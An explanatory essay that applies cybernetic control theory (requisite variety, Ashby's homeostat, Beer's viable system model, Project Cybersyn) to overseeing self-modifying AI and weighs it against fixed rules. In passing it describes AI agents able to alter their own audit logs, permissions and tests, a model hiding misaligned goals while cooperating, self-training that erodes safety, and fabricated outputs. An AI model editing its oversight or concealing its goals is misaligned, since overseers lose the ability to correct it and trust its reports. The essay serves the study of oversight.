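# Governing self-modifying AI by feedback or by fixed rules: the cybernetic approach and its critics

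## Feedback, variety and self-modifying AI: the ideas needed

Cybernetics is the study of how systems steer themselves by feedback, which means acting on the measured results of their earlier actions. The field took shape in the 1940s among mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and psychiatrists who saw the same circular pattern in machines, nervous systems and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took its name from the Greek word for a steersman, who compares the ship's heading with the course he wants, moves the rudder, and checks the heading again.

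A government, company or safety team in charge of an AI system also has to steer it, and several groups of researchers have applied cybernetic ideas to this task. Critics would rather write down the requirements in advance and have someone the system cannot influence judge whether it meets them. The disagreement is sharper when an AI system can change itself, because it may then alter the equipment its overseers use to steer it.

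### The control loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a regulator measures a system, compares the result with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The thermostat is the usual example. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) described one that keeps a tank of water between 36 and 37°C. That range is the set-point, the condition the loop is meant to maintain. A thermometer is the sensor, which measures the state of the system. The regulator compares the reading with the range and, if the water is too cold, switches on a heater, the actuator.

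Every such loop also has a delay. Heat takes time to spread through water, so the thermometer still reads "cold" for a while after the heater has supplied enough heat, and the temperature overshoots. If the delay is long enough, the temperature keeps swinging between too hot and too cold.

In AI governance, the sensor may be a test, an audit, a monitoring program or an incident report. The actuator may be retraining, a sanction or a halt. The delay is the time between a change in the system's behaviour and when a response takes effect.

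Feedback of this kind can correct for a disturbance only after it has caused an error. The thermostat cannot react to a cold flask put in the water until the water has begun to cool. Ashby argued that a regulator driven by error can therefore never be perfect. Its only information about a disturbance comes through the error, so the better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it receives. Such regulators are still useful because small errors usually do little harm and carry the information needed to prevent large ones. But they are inadequate when the first error is already a disaster. The alternative, which engineers call feedforward, is to react to a threat before it does damage, as a mouse does when it reaches its hole ahead of the cat. This needs a sensor that can detect the threat itself.

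The thermostat is a closed loop, since the measured result returns to the regulator. A heater on a timer is an open loop: it follows a plan fixed in advance, whatever the water is doing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a paper that applies cybernetics to AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and acts over many steps), give the standard formula for the closed case:

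u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t))

Here r is the target, y the measured output, u the corrective action, and K a number that sets how strongly the regulator reacts to the gap between r and y. In an open loop, y does not affect u, and errors accumulate unless the system is stable by itself.

Negative feedback reduces the gap between the system and its target, while positive feedback widens it. For example, when a microphone picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker, positive feedback turns a hum into a howl. "Negative" and "positive" describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is good or bad. An AI system whose improvements help it make further improvements is in a positive feedback loop, which may be good or bad depending on what is growing.

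### Requisite variety

Ashby's best-known result sets a limit on what a regulator can achieve. It concerns variety, the number of distinguishable states that a system can take. Counting is easiest in bits: one bit stands for two states, two bits for four, three bits for eight. The law of requisite variety is then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses and V(O) the variety of the outcomes that remain. A regulator needs enough different responses to offset the disturbances it faces, and where it falls short the remainder shows up in the results.

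Suppose eight different disturbances can affect a system and the regulator has two responses, A and B. The letters a to h in the table are the outcomes.

| Disturbance | Outcome under response A | Outcome under response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

If the regulator always gives response A, all eight outcomes occur. If it answers disturbances 1 to 4 with A and 5 to 8 with B, only four occur: a, b, c and d. No policy can leave fewer, because each outcome appears only once in each column. With two columns, an outcome can cover at most two disturbances, so eight disturbances need at least four outcomes. In bits, the variety of the disturbances (3) minus that of the responses (1) is 2, which corresponds to four outcomes.

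The law gives only a minimum. Eight responses could hold the outcome constant, but only if they were the right eight. In one of Ashby's tables, a regulator has four moves against five disturbances but can never produce one particular outcome, because none of its moves leads to it. Good regulation also doesn't always require a single outcome. If a, b, c and d are all acceptable, two responses are enough.

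The regulator's variety depends on its sensor as much as its actuator. Ashby's examples of failure include a railway signalman in fog, who has all his levers but cannot tell where the trains are, and a ship whose rudder is stuck. If an AI company has twenty possible remedies but its test returns only "pass" or "fail", it has only one bit of information for choosing among them.

The proof rests on a condition that popular accounts often drop: under any one response, different disturbances must lead to different outcomes. In the table, this means that no letter appears twice in the same column. Where the condition fails, the system absorbs some of the disturbance without help. Ashby gave a corrected formula for the case in which each outcome appears k times in a column:

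V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k

With k = 2, the eight disturbances and two responses could leave as few as two outcomes. A tortoise's shell works this way, reducing all sorts of blows and bites to much the same slight disturbance, so the tortoise does not need to tell them apart.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry by F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, calls this effect buffering. Heylighen and Joslyn reject the common version of the law, in which a regulator must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances. They point out that a bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. Wang and colleagues use the common version, with no term for buffering, to derive design principles for AI agents.

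The omission matters because some of the most useful controls on AI are buffers. Switching a system off leads to the same outcome, a stopped system, for many different faults, so an overseer who can do this does not need a separate remedy for each one. Somebody must still notice that there is a fault, and stopping must be an acceptable result.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, judged Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss good options. Ashby had already conceded much of this, writing that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, finds the difficulty in how disturbances are counted. Two disturbances that the same response can handle count as one, and the law depends heavily on that convention. The arithmetic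 is sound, but anyone who claims that human overseers lack the variety to govern an AI system needs to count the disturbances that require different responses, and the law does not supply that count.

### The homeostat

Unlike a thermostat, the homeostat, a machine Ashby built, could change its own wiring. The *Homeostat* entry on Principia Cybernetica Web dates it to the 1940s, and Ashby (1952) gives the details in *Design for a Brain*.

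The machine had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet turned away from its central position, its unit sent a current to the other three, and their currents pushed on the magnet in return. With suitable electrical settings, a magnet that Ashby pushed aside came back to the centre. This was the fast loop, ordinary negative feedback. With unsuitable settings, the currents drove the magnets further and further out.

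The slow loop dealt with that case. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose electrical values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches together gave 390,625 combinations. A switch moved only when its magnet had swung about 45° from the centre, and it kept stepping while the magnet stayed that far out.

In one demonstration Ashby let a single unit settle and then reversed a connection, so that every correction pushed the magnet the wrong way. The magnet swung past its limit, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth restored the balance.

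Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability. A fast loop corrects errors, and a slow loop changes the fast loop's settings when a vital variable leaves its limits. Di Paolo (2006) uses the phrase "double feedback" in lecture slides. Ashby contrasted ultrastability with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, an ordinary autopilot makes a small roll worse and keeps doing so to the end. An ultrastable one would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trigger changes of setting until one of them levelled the plane. The homeostat is thus an early machine model of self-correction by self-modification. Ashby wrote that machines had so far made little use of the principle.

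The method was crude because the switches changed settings without regard to which would work, and the machine dropped a bad setting only after it had failed in live operation. That is tolerable only if the failure is detected early enough. Ashby made the same point about animals, arguing that the limits that trigger a change of behaviour must lie inside the limits of survival.

The settings also suited only the conditions in which the machine had found them. Ashby once joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then found new settings that restored its stability. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new settings depended on the magnets being joined. A self-modifying system that behaves well under supervision may likewise depend on that supervision.

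The homeostat's 45° limit did not change during a run, and no position of the switches could move it. The machine altered how it pursued its goal, but the goal and the alarm stayed as Ashby had set them. In his textbook, Ashby likewise assumes throughout that outside considerations have already determined what counts as acceptable.

Wang and colleagues interpret ultrastability more permissively, letting the slow loop change the acceptable region when repeated violations suggest that the region is inadequate. For an AI agent, this may mean reformulating the goal, though they also allow for handing the question to a human. A machine that can change its own limits can end a violation by moving the limit, whereas a machine of Ashby's kind has to behave differently.

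### Recursion and the observer

Recursion, in this field, means applying regulation to regulation, and writers use the word for two different arrangements.

One idea is nesting. Ryan quotes the economist Herbert Simon's description of a hierarchy as a system made of sub-systems, each of which is also a hierarchy, down to some lowest level. Regulators can nest in the same way. For example, a developer's own tests run inside a company's audit, which falls under a public authority's inspection, and each level has its own target and its own sensor. Stafford Beer's model of organisations also uses nesting.

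The other arrangement is a loop that revises its own rules. The homeostat did this only in part, because it changed its settings but not the condition that triggered a change. The two arrangements can occur separately, since nested regulators may leave every rule unchanged and a single program may rewrite its own rules with no regulator above it.

Second-order cybernetics, which Heinz von Foerster and others developed from the late 1960s, treats the observer or regulator as part of the system observed. For example, a safety team whose test results feed into the next round of training changes the model it measures. Wang and colleagues use the idea in a narrower, engineering sense, in which a second-order regulator uses the record of a first-order regulator's performance to choose a new control law for it.

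### What AI systems can change about themselves

A self-modifying AI is an AI system that makes lasting changes to its own weights, memory, tools, instructions or code. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a system can improve after its release. In test-time learning, the system changes its own state. In test-time scaling, it uses more computation on a problem, for instance by producing many answers and taking a vote. Only test-time learning is self-modification, because test-time scaling typically leaves no lasting change in the system.

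The parts open to change differ in how deep they lie:

- The weights are the numbers inside the model that training has set. A system may update all of them, or only a small part, such as an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or the normalisation layers, which rescale signals on their way through the network.
- The memory holds records of earlier work that the model can look up in later tasks.
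- The tools are programs that the model can call. Some agents also keep a library of skills, procedures that worked before and that they can use again.
- The controller files belong to the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permissions. An agent with write access to these files can change its own standing orders.
- The research process consists of the experiments, data and code that produce the next version of the system.

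Changes to the research process can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which the modifications also improve the process that produces later modifications.

One technique that Niu and colleagues describe uses a complete feedback loop inside a working model. A model trained on one kind of image is given another kind after its release, without the correct answers. It can still calculate the entropy of its own predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers. It then adjusts its normalisation layers to lower the entropy, which makes its predictions more decisive. In the terms used above, the sensor is the model's own confidence, the set-point is low entropy and the actuator is an update to its weights. All three are inside the system, and none of them detects whether an answer is right. The method can make a model more accurate on unfamiliar images, but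 it would work the same way on wrong predictions, making the model more confident in its mistakes.

Self-modification is harder to delimit in practice than its definition suggests. Niu and colleagues have a separate category for systems whose experience in use is stored for later offline training. A company that retrains its model on such records is modifying the model in the ordinary way. But if the model has also selected the data, written the training code and evaluated the results, it has done most of the modification itself, even if an employee gives the final approval.

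### Rules as parts of a loop

Rule-based governance sets requirements in advance and judges compliance against their text. An example is the requirement that "No agent may widen its own access permissions without the approval of a named person." This kind of governance seems to be the opposite of feedback, because its requirements do not vary with results.

A scheme from the study of regulation makes the contrast between feedback and fixed rules less stark. In 2001 Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin drew openly on cybernetics to divide regulation into setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. The legal scholar Karen Yeung drew on their scheme in 2017 for her concept of algorithmic regulation, and Ulbricht and Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* later reviewed the concept as a mode of social coordination and control. An LSE article on the same subject labels the three components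 "directors", "detectors" and "effectors", which correspond to the set-point, sensor and actuator in a feedback loop.

A rule can be the fixed target of one feedback loop and an adjustable part of another. A speed limit may stay the same for years, but when cameras measure speed and fines change what drivers do, it is the set-point of a closed loop. Without the cameras the loop is open, because the authorities do not learn whether drivers keep to the limit. The closed loop controls only speed, which is what it measures. If the authorities also count road deaths and lower the limit in response, they are running a second, slower loop around the first. In the homeostat's terms, the speed limit is then one of the settings and the death rate is the vital variable.

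Yeung's classification of algorithmic regulation covers both fixed and adaptive standards. It also distinguishes monitoring based on past records from monitoring based on predictions, and automatic responses from recommendations to a human, which gives eight combinations.

Supporters of feedback and supporters of fixed rules can both accept the need to measure and correct a system, but they disagree about which parts of the feedback loop should stay fixed and who may change the others. The question of who may change them was easier with older technology, which could not alter the equipment that monitored it. A car, for example, cannot edit a speed camera. But an AI agent may have write access to the log its auditors read, the file that lists its permissions, and the tests that decide whether its next version goes into use.

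## The case for governing AI by feedback

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each AI system helps build its successor, so a small fault in the first may become a large one later. Developers can try to get the first system exactly right, or they can measure each version and correct it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for correction in a blog post, *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025). Alignment means that a system pursues the aims its developers intend.

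Millidge rejects an assumption he finds in much of the older writing on alignment, that nobody can steer recursive self-improvement once it has begun. He agrees that the task would be hopeless if this were true. Developers would have to give the first system exactly the right values and hope that these survived every later revision, even though acceptable values are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and any revision might shift them.

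### The rocket

He imagines a world whose engineers have never thought of feedback. They try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and letting it coast. Turbulence and small variations in thrust change the angle slightly, and by the time the rocket reaches the orbit of Mars it is millions of kilometres off course. Physicists in that world could argue that no calculation will ever be precise enough, and they would be right about unguided rockets. Real spacecraft arrive because their sensors detect departures from the course and their thrusters correct them, so nobody needs to predict which departures will occur.

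Millidge claims three advantages for this way of steering:

- The starting point matters less. A guided rocket can recover from a poor launch angle, though not from a launch straight into the ground. Developers would likewise need a sensible set of initial values rather than a perfect one, and Millidge thought that models of early 2025 such as Anthropic's Claude might already be good enough.
- A rough model of the system is enough. Close to the target, many systems respond roughly in proportion to a small push, so a controller can rely on a straight-line approximation. By keeping the system close to the target, the controller also keeps the approximation accurate.
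- The controller can be much simpler than what it controls. A thermostat does not calculate how air moves around a room, and hunger and thirst regulate complicated animals fairly well. This matters because people will probably have to oversee very capable systems with less capable tools.

### A growing error, with and without correction

Some simple arithmetic makes the first two advantages concrete. Suppose a single number measures how far a system's values are from the target, and each round of self-improvement increases that error by 20%. An error of 0.01 then becomes, after 30 rounds,

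0.01 × 1.2³⁰ ≈ 2.4

Now suppose the overseers measure the error in each round and subtract half of it. The error is multiplied by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so it shrinks by 30% a round, and after 30 rounds it is less than a millionth.

In practice each round would probably bring some new disturbance. If that adds 0.01 every time, the error never reaches zero. It settles at the level where the shrinkage and the disturbance cancel out:

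e = 0.7e + 0.01, so e = 0.01 / 0.3 ≈ 0.03

The strength of the correction makes a large difference, as the table shows for the same growth and the same disturbance.

| Correction per round, as a share of the measured error | Multiplier per round | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | Grows without limit |
| 10% | 1.1 | Grows without limit, but more slowly |
| 50% | 0.7 | Settles at about 0.03 |
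| 120% | 0 | Settles at 0.01 |
| 250% | −1.3 | Swings from side to side, further each time |

With the 50% correction, the starting error hardly matters. A system that began with an error fifty times larger, at 0.5, would still end up at about 0.03 after 30 rounds. The correction can also work when the overseers are wrong about the growth rate. If the error really grows by 40% a round, the same correction still makes it level off, though at 0.1. At 60%, the error grows without limit. The overseers therefore do not need to know the growth rate, as long as their correction exceeds it.

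The leftover 0.03 is a familiar problem in engineering. A proportional controller, which reacts only to the size of the current error, leaves some error behind whenever a disturbance is constant. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in several popular methods of steering language models, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals as it runs. The usual remedy is to add an integral term, which sums past errors so that the response grows while an error persists. A derivative term, which reacts to how fast the error is changing, reduces overshoot. Engineers call a controller with all three terms a PID controller, and in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments it brought the leftover error close to zero.

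The 20% figure is invented, but there is evidence that errors build up over rounds. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared the safety of language models before and after they trained on their own generated data. Every model became less safe, and the decline continued as training went on. *ANCHOR* (2026) tried a remedy close to Millidge's proposal, in which a separate language model inspected a self-training system at several points in each round and gave it feedback. The system accumulated fewer errors and lost less safety, and it kept most of its abilities.

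A third experiment is harder to interpret. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) took a small language model through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. A monitor scored how far the model's output had drifted and halted the run if the score passed 0.44. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, while quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. All 170 violations of the safety constraints came from the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the absence of violations in coding to rules that are easy to verify, which suggests that the feedback loop worked best where measurement was easiest. But they report inconsistent figures, stating in one place that 91.5% of tasks converged within the limit and in another that 72.5% did not.

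### What the loop needs

Millidge thinks a feedback loop needs sensors, which for alignment would be tests that run quickly and cover most of the ways a system's values could go wrong. An error that no test covers is not corrected, so in the example above it would keep growing by 20% a round. In principle, developers can observe far more of an AI system than engineers can of a rocket, because they have all its weights, internal signals and code. But they cannot yet read the system's values from these, and Millidge expects that full observation will need major advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

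The loop also needs actuators to correct the system. Developers already have several, including further training, steering internal signals and editing particular concepts. Together these must be able to counter every kind of drift, and each must push in the right direction. In Millidge's example of a dial marked "go left", turning the dial further must take the system further left, but the exact distance per turn does not matter.

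The target has to be definite enough for a computer to calculate how far the system is from it. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, a paper that calls for formal control theory in alignment research, gives a toy model that shows how much this asks:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c · w(t) + noise

Here w stands for the model's weights, u for the correction, and y for a safety score that the overseers want to keep near a target. The vector c lists how much each weight contributes to the score. Perrier assumes that c is known, which lets standard methods calculate a good correction, but for a real language model most of the difficulty is in finding anything like c.

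Finally, delays must be short. Millidge thinks AI has an advantage over rockets here, because developers can pause a system after each round for as long as their tests take. He expects rounds that involve retraining to last weeks or months, which would leave time for people to take part even without a pause. He thinks a "mostly aligned" system should accept the pause, and he recommends starting with one that is already well aligned and open to correction.

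### Replies to the argument

Readers of the post raised several objections, and feedback can answer some of them better than others.

One reader objected that nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement. Rocket engineers can correct a course because they know the laws of motion and can work out what a good course looks like. Feedback partly answers this objection, since a loop can cope with a growth rate that its designers have misjudged, but only if the surprises stay within limits. Perrier describes robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with poorly understood systems, as coping with bounded uncertainty, and there are no agreed bounds for recursive self-improvement. Another reader pointed out that AI systems may change in jumps. A system might behave quite differently once it gains a new ability, and a straight-line approximation from before the jump would then be useless.

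*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still lists as an open question how alignment holds up when a system revises its own method of improvement over many updates. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about what recursive self-improvement would produce. It might fizzle out, yield a stronger version of today's AI, or lead to systems that act on their own in the physical world. In the most extreme case, the system would understand the world in ways that people cannot follow. Asking people for feedback would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. A feedback loop that uses human judgment as its sensor would fail at that point, however quickly it ran.

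Critics also called the target vague. One argued that if developers could measure how far a model was from the target, they could adjust its weights until the distance was zero and would have no use for control theory. That would be enough for a system that then stayed the same, but a self-improving system changes again in the next round. The developers would have to measure and adjust again, which is a feedback loop. Feedback is therefore still needed, but the critic is right that control theory cannot supply the target or a way to measure the distance from it. If developers use a stand-in for what they want, the loop will hold the stand-in steady whether or not they get what they want.

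The most serious reply was that the argument addresses small errors that grow, while pessimists fear that the first system already has the wrong goals and cooperates only because it is too weak to gain by resisting. Feedback cannot correct those goals unless the sensors can detect them despite the cooperation. In the arithmetic above, the overseers subtract half of the error they measure, so if they measure none, they correct none. Recommending that developers start with a well-aligned model does not help, because the dispute is about whether they have one. Better interpretability might reveal the hidden goals so that the loop could correct them, but the gain in safety would then come from the advance in measurement.

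Some readers felt that the post only listed hard problems that safety researchers had been discussing for more than fifteen years. Millidge describes his questions as "fairly obvious yet unanswered". His argument establishes only that an imperfect start does not by itself doom the process if overseers can see the errors and correct them faster than they grow.

### Four conditions for being in control

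Millidge assumes that somebody has already chosen the target. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) include that choice in control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for instance, because it happens whatever anyone does. Their definition concerns whether people get what they want, not only whether they can command a particular machine. By this definition, people lose some control if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, even though no AI system gains any.

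Chin and colleagues set out four conditions:

- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to change them. A traveller who refuses to leave the planned route when the road is blocked may miss the flight and lose the whole holiday.
- There must be a working control loop. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom it had detected 5.6 seconds earlier, because it had failed to classify her correctly or predict her path.
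- The system must have requisite variety. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will in fact do (effective variety), and only the latter counts. A heater with a setting that keeps it from ever running at full power may fail in a blizzard, even if its full power would be enough.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company depends on drivers who want to arrive on time, though it need not care whether they also want to learn the guitar.

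The distinction between intrinsic and effective variety is useful for AI governance. A company may have the authority to withdraw a dangerous model but be so reluctant to lose the revenue that it never would. Withdrawal is then part of the company's intrinsic variety but not its effective variety, so it should not count as an available response under Ashby's law.

Chin and colleagues also identify a trade-off between variety and alignment. An agent that is allowed to write its own tools can handle more problems but also has more ways to work against its owner. Restricting the agent reduces both. They therefore do not recommend giving every part of a system as much freedom to adapt as possible.

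The account also weakens the complaint about vague targets, because Chin and colleagues allow goals that nobody can state exactly. A research department, for example, can aim for new insights without knowing which ones it will find. But this works because people judge the results as they come in. An automated loop that runs too fast for people to judge its results needs a target it can calculate.

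None of the four conditions requires the rules to keep changing. A legislature that can amend its laws, with inspectors to find violations and courts willing to impose a range of penalties, could meet all of them. Rules that nobody can amend or nobody enforces would not meet the conditions, but few defenders of fixed rules want such rules.

### Does requisite variety rule out one-off audits?

Some advocates of feedback make the stronger claim that Ashby's law shows one-off checks are inadequate. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies the law to companies that use many AI agents, and argues that a one-time audit cannot be the only form of oversight because the agents keep choosing new courses of action. Janssen calls this argument "an application, not an information-theoretic proof" and grades it as a defensible but contestable inference. *The CASE Framework*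 (2026), another paper on governing company agents, repeats the argument.

The conclusion about audits is reasonable, because in the earlier table of eight disturbances and two responses, an auditor who chooses response A on the first day and then leaves does not narrow the outcomes. The exception is buffering. If an audit confirms that an agent runs on a computer with no outside connection, that isolation protects against many possible faults at once, for as long as it lasts.

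Even without Ashby's argument, there are reasons to doubt one-off audits. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that how well agents follow rules depends on the situation and its pressures, so a good result in one situation may not carry over to another. Self-modifying systems raise a more basic problem, because the version that passed the audit may no longer be the one in use.

But the argument against one-off audits does not count against fixed rules. The best policy in that table, A for the first four disturbances and B for the rest, is itself a fixed rule that somebody could have written years in advance. The limit in Ashby's law depends on how many responses a regulator has, not on when they were chosen or whether they can be revised. A rulebook with 20 yes-or-no conditions can have enormous variety, since it can distinguish 1,048,576 situations and could in principle prescribe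 a different response to each. Somebody must check the conditions as events unfold, but the rules need not change.

To argue from the law against fixed rules, an advocate of feedback must also assume that the system will produce situations nobody foresaw. A large number of situations is not enough, because one rule can cover a whole class of them. Chin and colleagues come close to this assumption when they observe that the variety a system must face is not always fully known in advance, and that a social system with enough variety now may not have enough later.

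*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives a practical reason to govern AI by feedback. Companies that sell agent software cannot list every action an agent might take, because each customer connects the agent to different tools. One customer's agent may refund orders while another's sets up accounts. The paper proposes letting customers extend the list. When an agent attempts an unlisted action, the software blocks it and reports the attempt to an operator, who defines the action so that rules can apply to it. Letting definitions change makes records that name an action ambiguous, so the software must keep every old definition and link each record to the one in force at the time.

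Refusing every action that isn't on a growing list of approved ones combines both approaches. The growing list is a feedback loop, but the default refusal is a fixed rule that already covers actions nobody has thought of. The drawback is that the agent can do nothing new until someone approves it.

A default refusal does not prevent harm that comes from a combination of individually permitted actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns of this, and Janssen gives the example of one agent that reads confidential documents about a planned deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. If information passes from the first to the second, the company may have broken the law although neither agent exceeded its permissions. A rule-writer who foresaw the danger could require the software to track where information came from. Otherwise, the rule-writer would have to learn of the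 danger from a leak, and could add the rule only if something had detected the leak.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Conitzer notes that leading AI models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he doubts that anyone had clearly anticipated them. His observation supports the premise that surprises occur, but we can't tell from it how many of them a cautious default would have stopped.

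## The case for recursion: nested regulators, and regulators inside the system they regulate

An operator who has to approve every new action by an AI agent can keep up with a few agents but not with thousands. The operator may also approve the wrong actions, and a loop with a single regulator cannot detect those mistakes. Supporters of recursion conclude that regulation itself needs regulating. Some nest regulators inside one another, so that each solves most of its own problems and passes the rest to the level above. Others treat the regulator as part of the system, with habits and effects that also need watching.

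### Beer's viable system model

The best-known nested design is the viable system model of Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician and former production controller of a steelworks. Beer called a system viable if it could exist independently. In *The Viable System Model* (1989), he traced the idea to 1947, when he began a year in charge of an army unit of 180 illiterate soldiers. A psychiatrist had graded all of them as having abnormal personalities. They kept discipline through violence in the barracks, yet the unit did what the army needed, and visitors found it extraordinary as a whole. Beer began to suspect that the same patterns of regulation recur in individuals, groups and entire organisations.

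He eventually concluded that every viable system needs five functions. The examples in the table come from an imaginary company that runs AI agents.

| Function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Does the work the organisation exists to do | Teams that run agents for customers |
| Coordination | Stops the producing units from disrupting one another | A shared timetable for changes to common databases |
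| Control | Divides resources among the units and holds them to account | A department that sets each team's budget and permissions |
| Intelligence | Watches the outside world and looks ahead | Researchers who study new kinds of attack |
| Identity | Decides what the organisation is for, and settles disputes between control and intelligence | The board |

Beer's central principle is that every viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system. Each team in the table would therefore have its own five functions. For instance, someone in the team would watch for new attacks on its agents, and someone would decide which customers it serves. The company would itself be one of the producing units of an industry.

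The structure repeats because of requisite variety, which Beer thought as important to management as Newton's laws are to physics. No head office can have a response ready for everything that might happen in every team, so it has to reduce the variety that reaches it, widen its own range of responses, or both. Suppose 100 teams each meet 1,000 problems a month and solve 99% of them. Head office then receives 1,000 problems instead of 100,000. If ten divisions sit between the teams and head office, and each solves 99% of what its teams pass up, head office receives 10.

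This arithmetic works only if the teams recognise the problems they cannot solve. If one problem in 1,000 is of a kind that no level recognises, 100 of the 100,000 go unsolved and unreported, and adding levels that also miss them doesn't help. AI oversight can have this weakness when copies of one model do the work, check it and review the checks.

Bad news can also get lost on its way up, because managers soften it or wait to see whether the trouble passes. To prevent this, Beer added the algedonic channel, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It carries signals of serious trouble past the intermediate levels to somebody with the authority to act. The channel is a fairly rigid part of an otherwise flexible design, because somebody has to decide beforehand what sets off the alarm, and the managers it bypasses must not be able to silence it, much as Ashby's homeostat could not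 move its own 45° limit.

Beer claimed to have mapped brains and firms on to the same formal structure, which he distinguished from an analogy such as comparing a firm's messages to nerve signals. He accepted that nobody can prove such a model and appealed to falsifiability instead, reporting that the pattern held as he and others mapped more systems. But he also recalled Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for anyone interested only in its extension in space and time. Almost anything can be mapped on to almost anything else, and an analyst who looks for the model's five functions in a surviving company will usually find something to fit each one, so a successful mapping is weak evidence for the model.

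A harder test would be to predict which organisations will fail from the functions they lack. Espejo and Gill, in *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*, point to successful applications in many private and public organisations, but successes alone don't provide that test, because those organisations might have done as well without the model.

### Project Cybersyn

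The largest trial of Beer's ideas took place in Chile between 1971 and 1973. Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over many companies and needed a way to run them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer working for the government, wrote to Beer in July 1971 about applying his methods nationally. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how Beer and a Chilean team designed cybernetic models of nationalised factories and a network for sending economic data quickly.

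The network consisted of telex machines, which sent typed messages over a wire to a distant printer. The previous government had bought them and left them in a warehouse, according to the website 421. In Santiago, staff punched the incoming figures onto cards and fed them into an IBM mainframe. The plan also included a simulator of the economy, statistical software called Cyberstride, and an operations room where officials would sit surrounded by screens.

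Each factory was to report on a few indices built from three figures. Actuality was what the factory achieved that day, capability was the best it could do with its existing resources, and potentiality was the best it could do if investment removed its bottlenecks. Take a plant that makes 60 tonnes a day, could make 80 as it stands, and could make 100 after investment:

productivity = 60 / 80 = 0.75

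latency = 80 / 100 = 0.8

performance = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6

Because the ratios have no units, officials could compare a cement works with a textile mill. If an index left its expected range, the software was to alert the factory's manager first. The alert would go to the next level up only if the trouble lasted beyond an agreed time. This rule applied Beer's recursion by giving each level a chance to solve its own problems while limiting how long it could hide them.

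In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks it still had. It survived the strike, which ended in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

The network was useful in the strike because it allowed fast communication. The operations room was not yet ready, and a telex exchange designed without any cybernetic theory might have served as well. No one can separate the network's effect from that of the loyal drivers, the volunteers and the army. Beer wanted factories to settle most matters themselves, but in the emergency officials used the same network to direct supplies from the centre. Whether a system is recursive in Beer's sense depends on who makes the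 decisions, which no one can tell from the equipment alone.

The project's end is no better as evidence, because a military coup overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, before the factory loops had run long enough to show whether they worked. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) notes that the system was still incomplete at the time. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort", while Beer considered it the most significant application of his approach.

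### Nested oversight for AI agents

*The CASE Framework* applies Beer's design to companies that run many AI agents. It assigns a different discipline to each scale: control theory to the single agent, the theory of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, cybernetics to teams of people and agents, and operations engineering to the whole fleet. Beer's recursion becomes "federated supervision", in which each department runs a complete oversight loop for its own agents within limits the company sets for everyone. The algedonic channel becomes a class of alerts that bypass the support desk and go to the responsible executive.

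The paper illustrates the need for such alerts with an invented case. An agent mistakes a harmless login for a break-in and records the break-in in a memory it shares with other agents. The other agents act on the record, locking accounts and quarantining devices. The staff then receive thousands of plausible tickets, none of which shows that they all result from a single mistake. An alarm triggered by the number of locked accounts would reach an executive before anyone had worked through the tickets.

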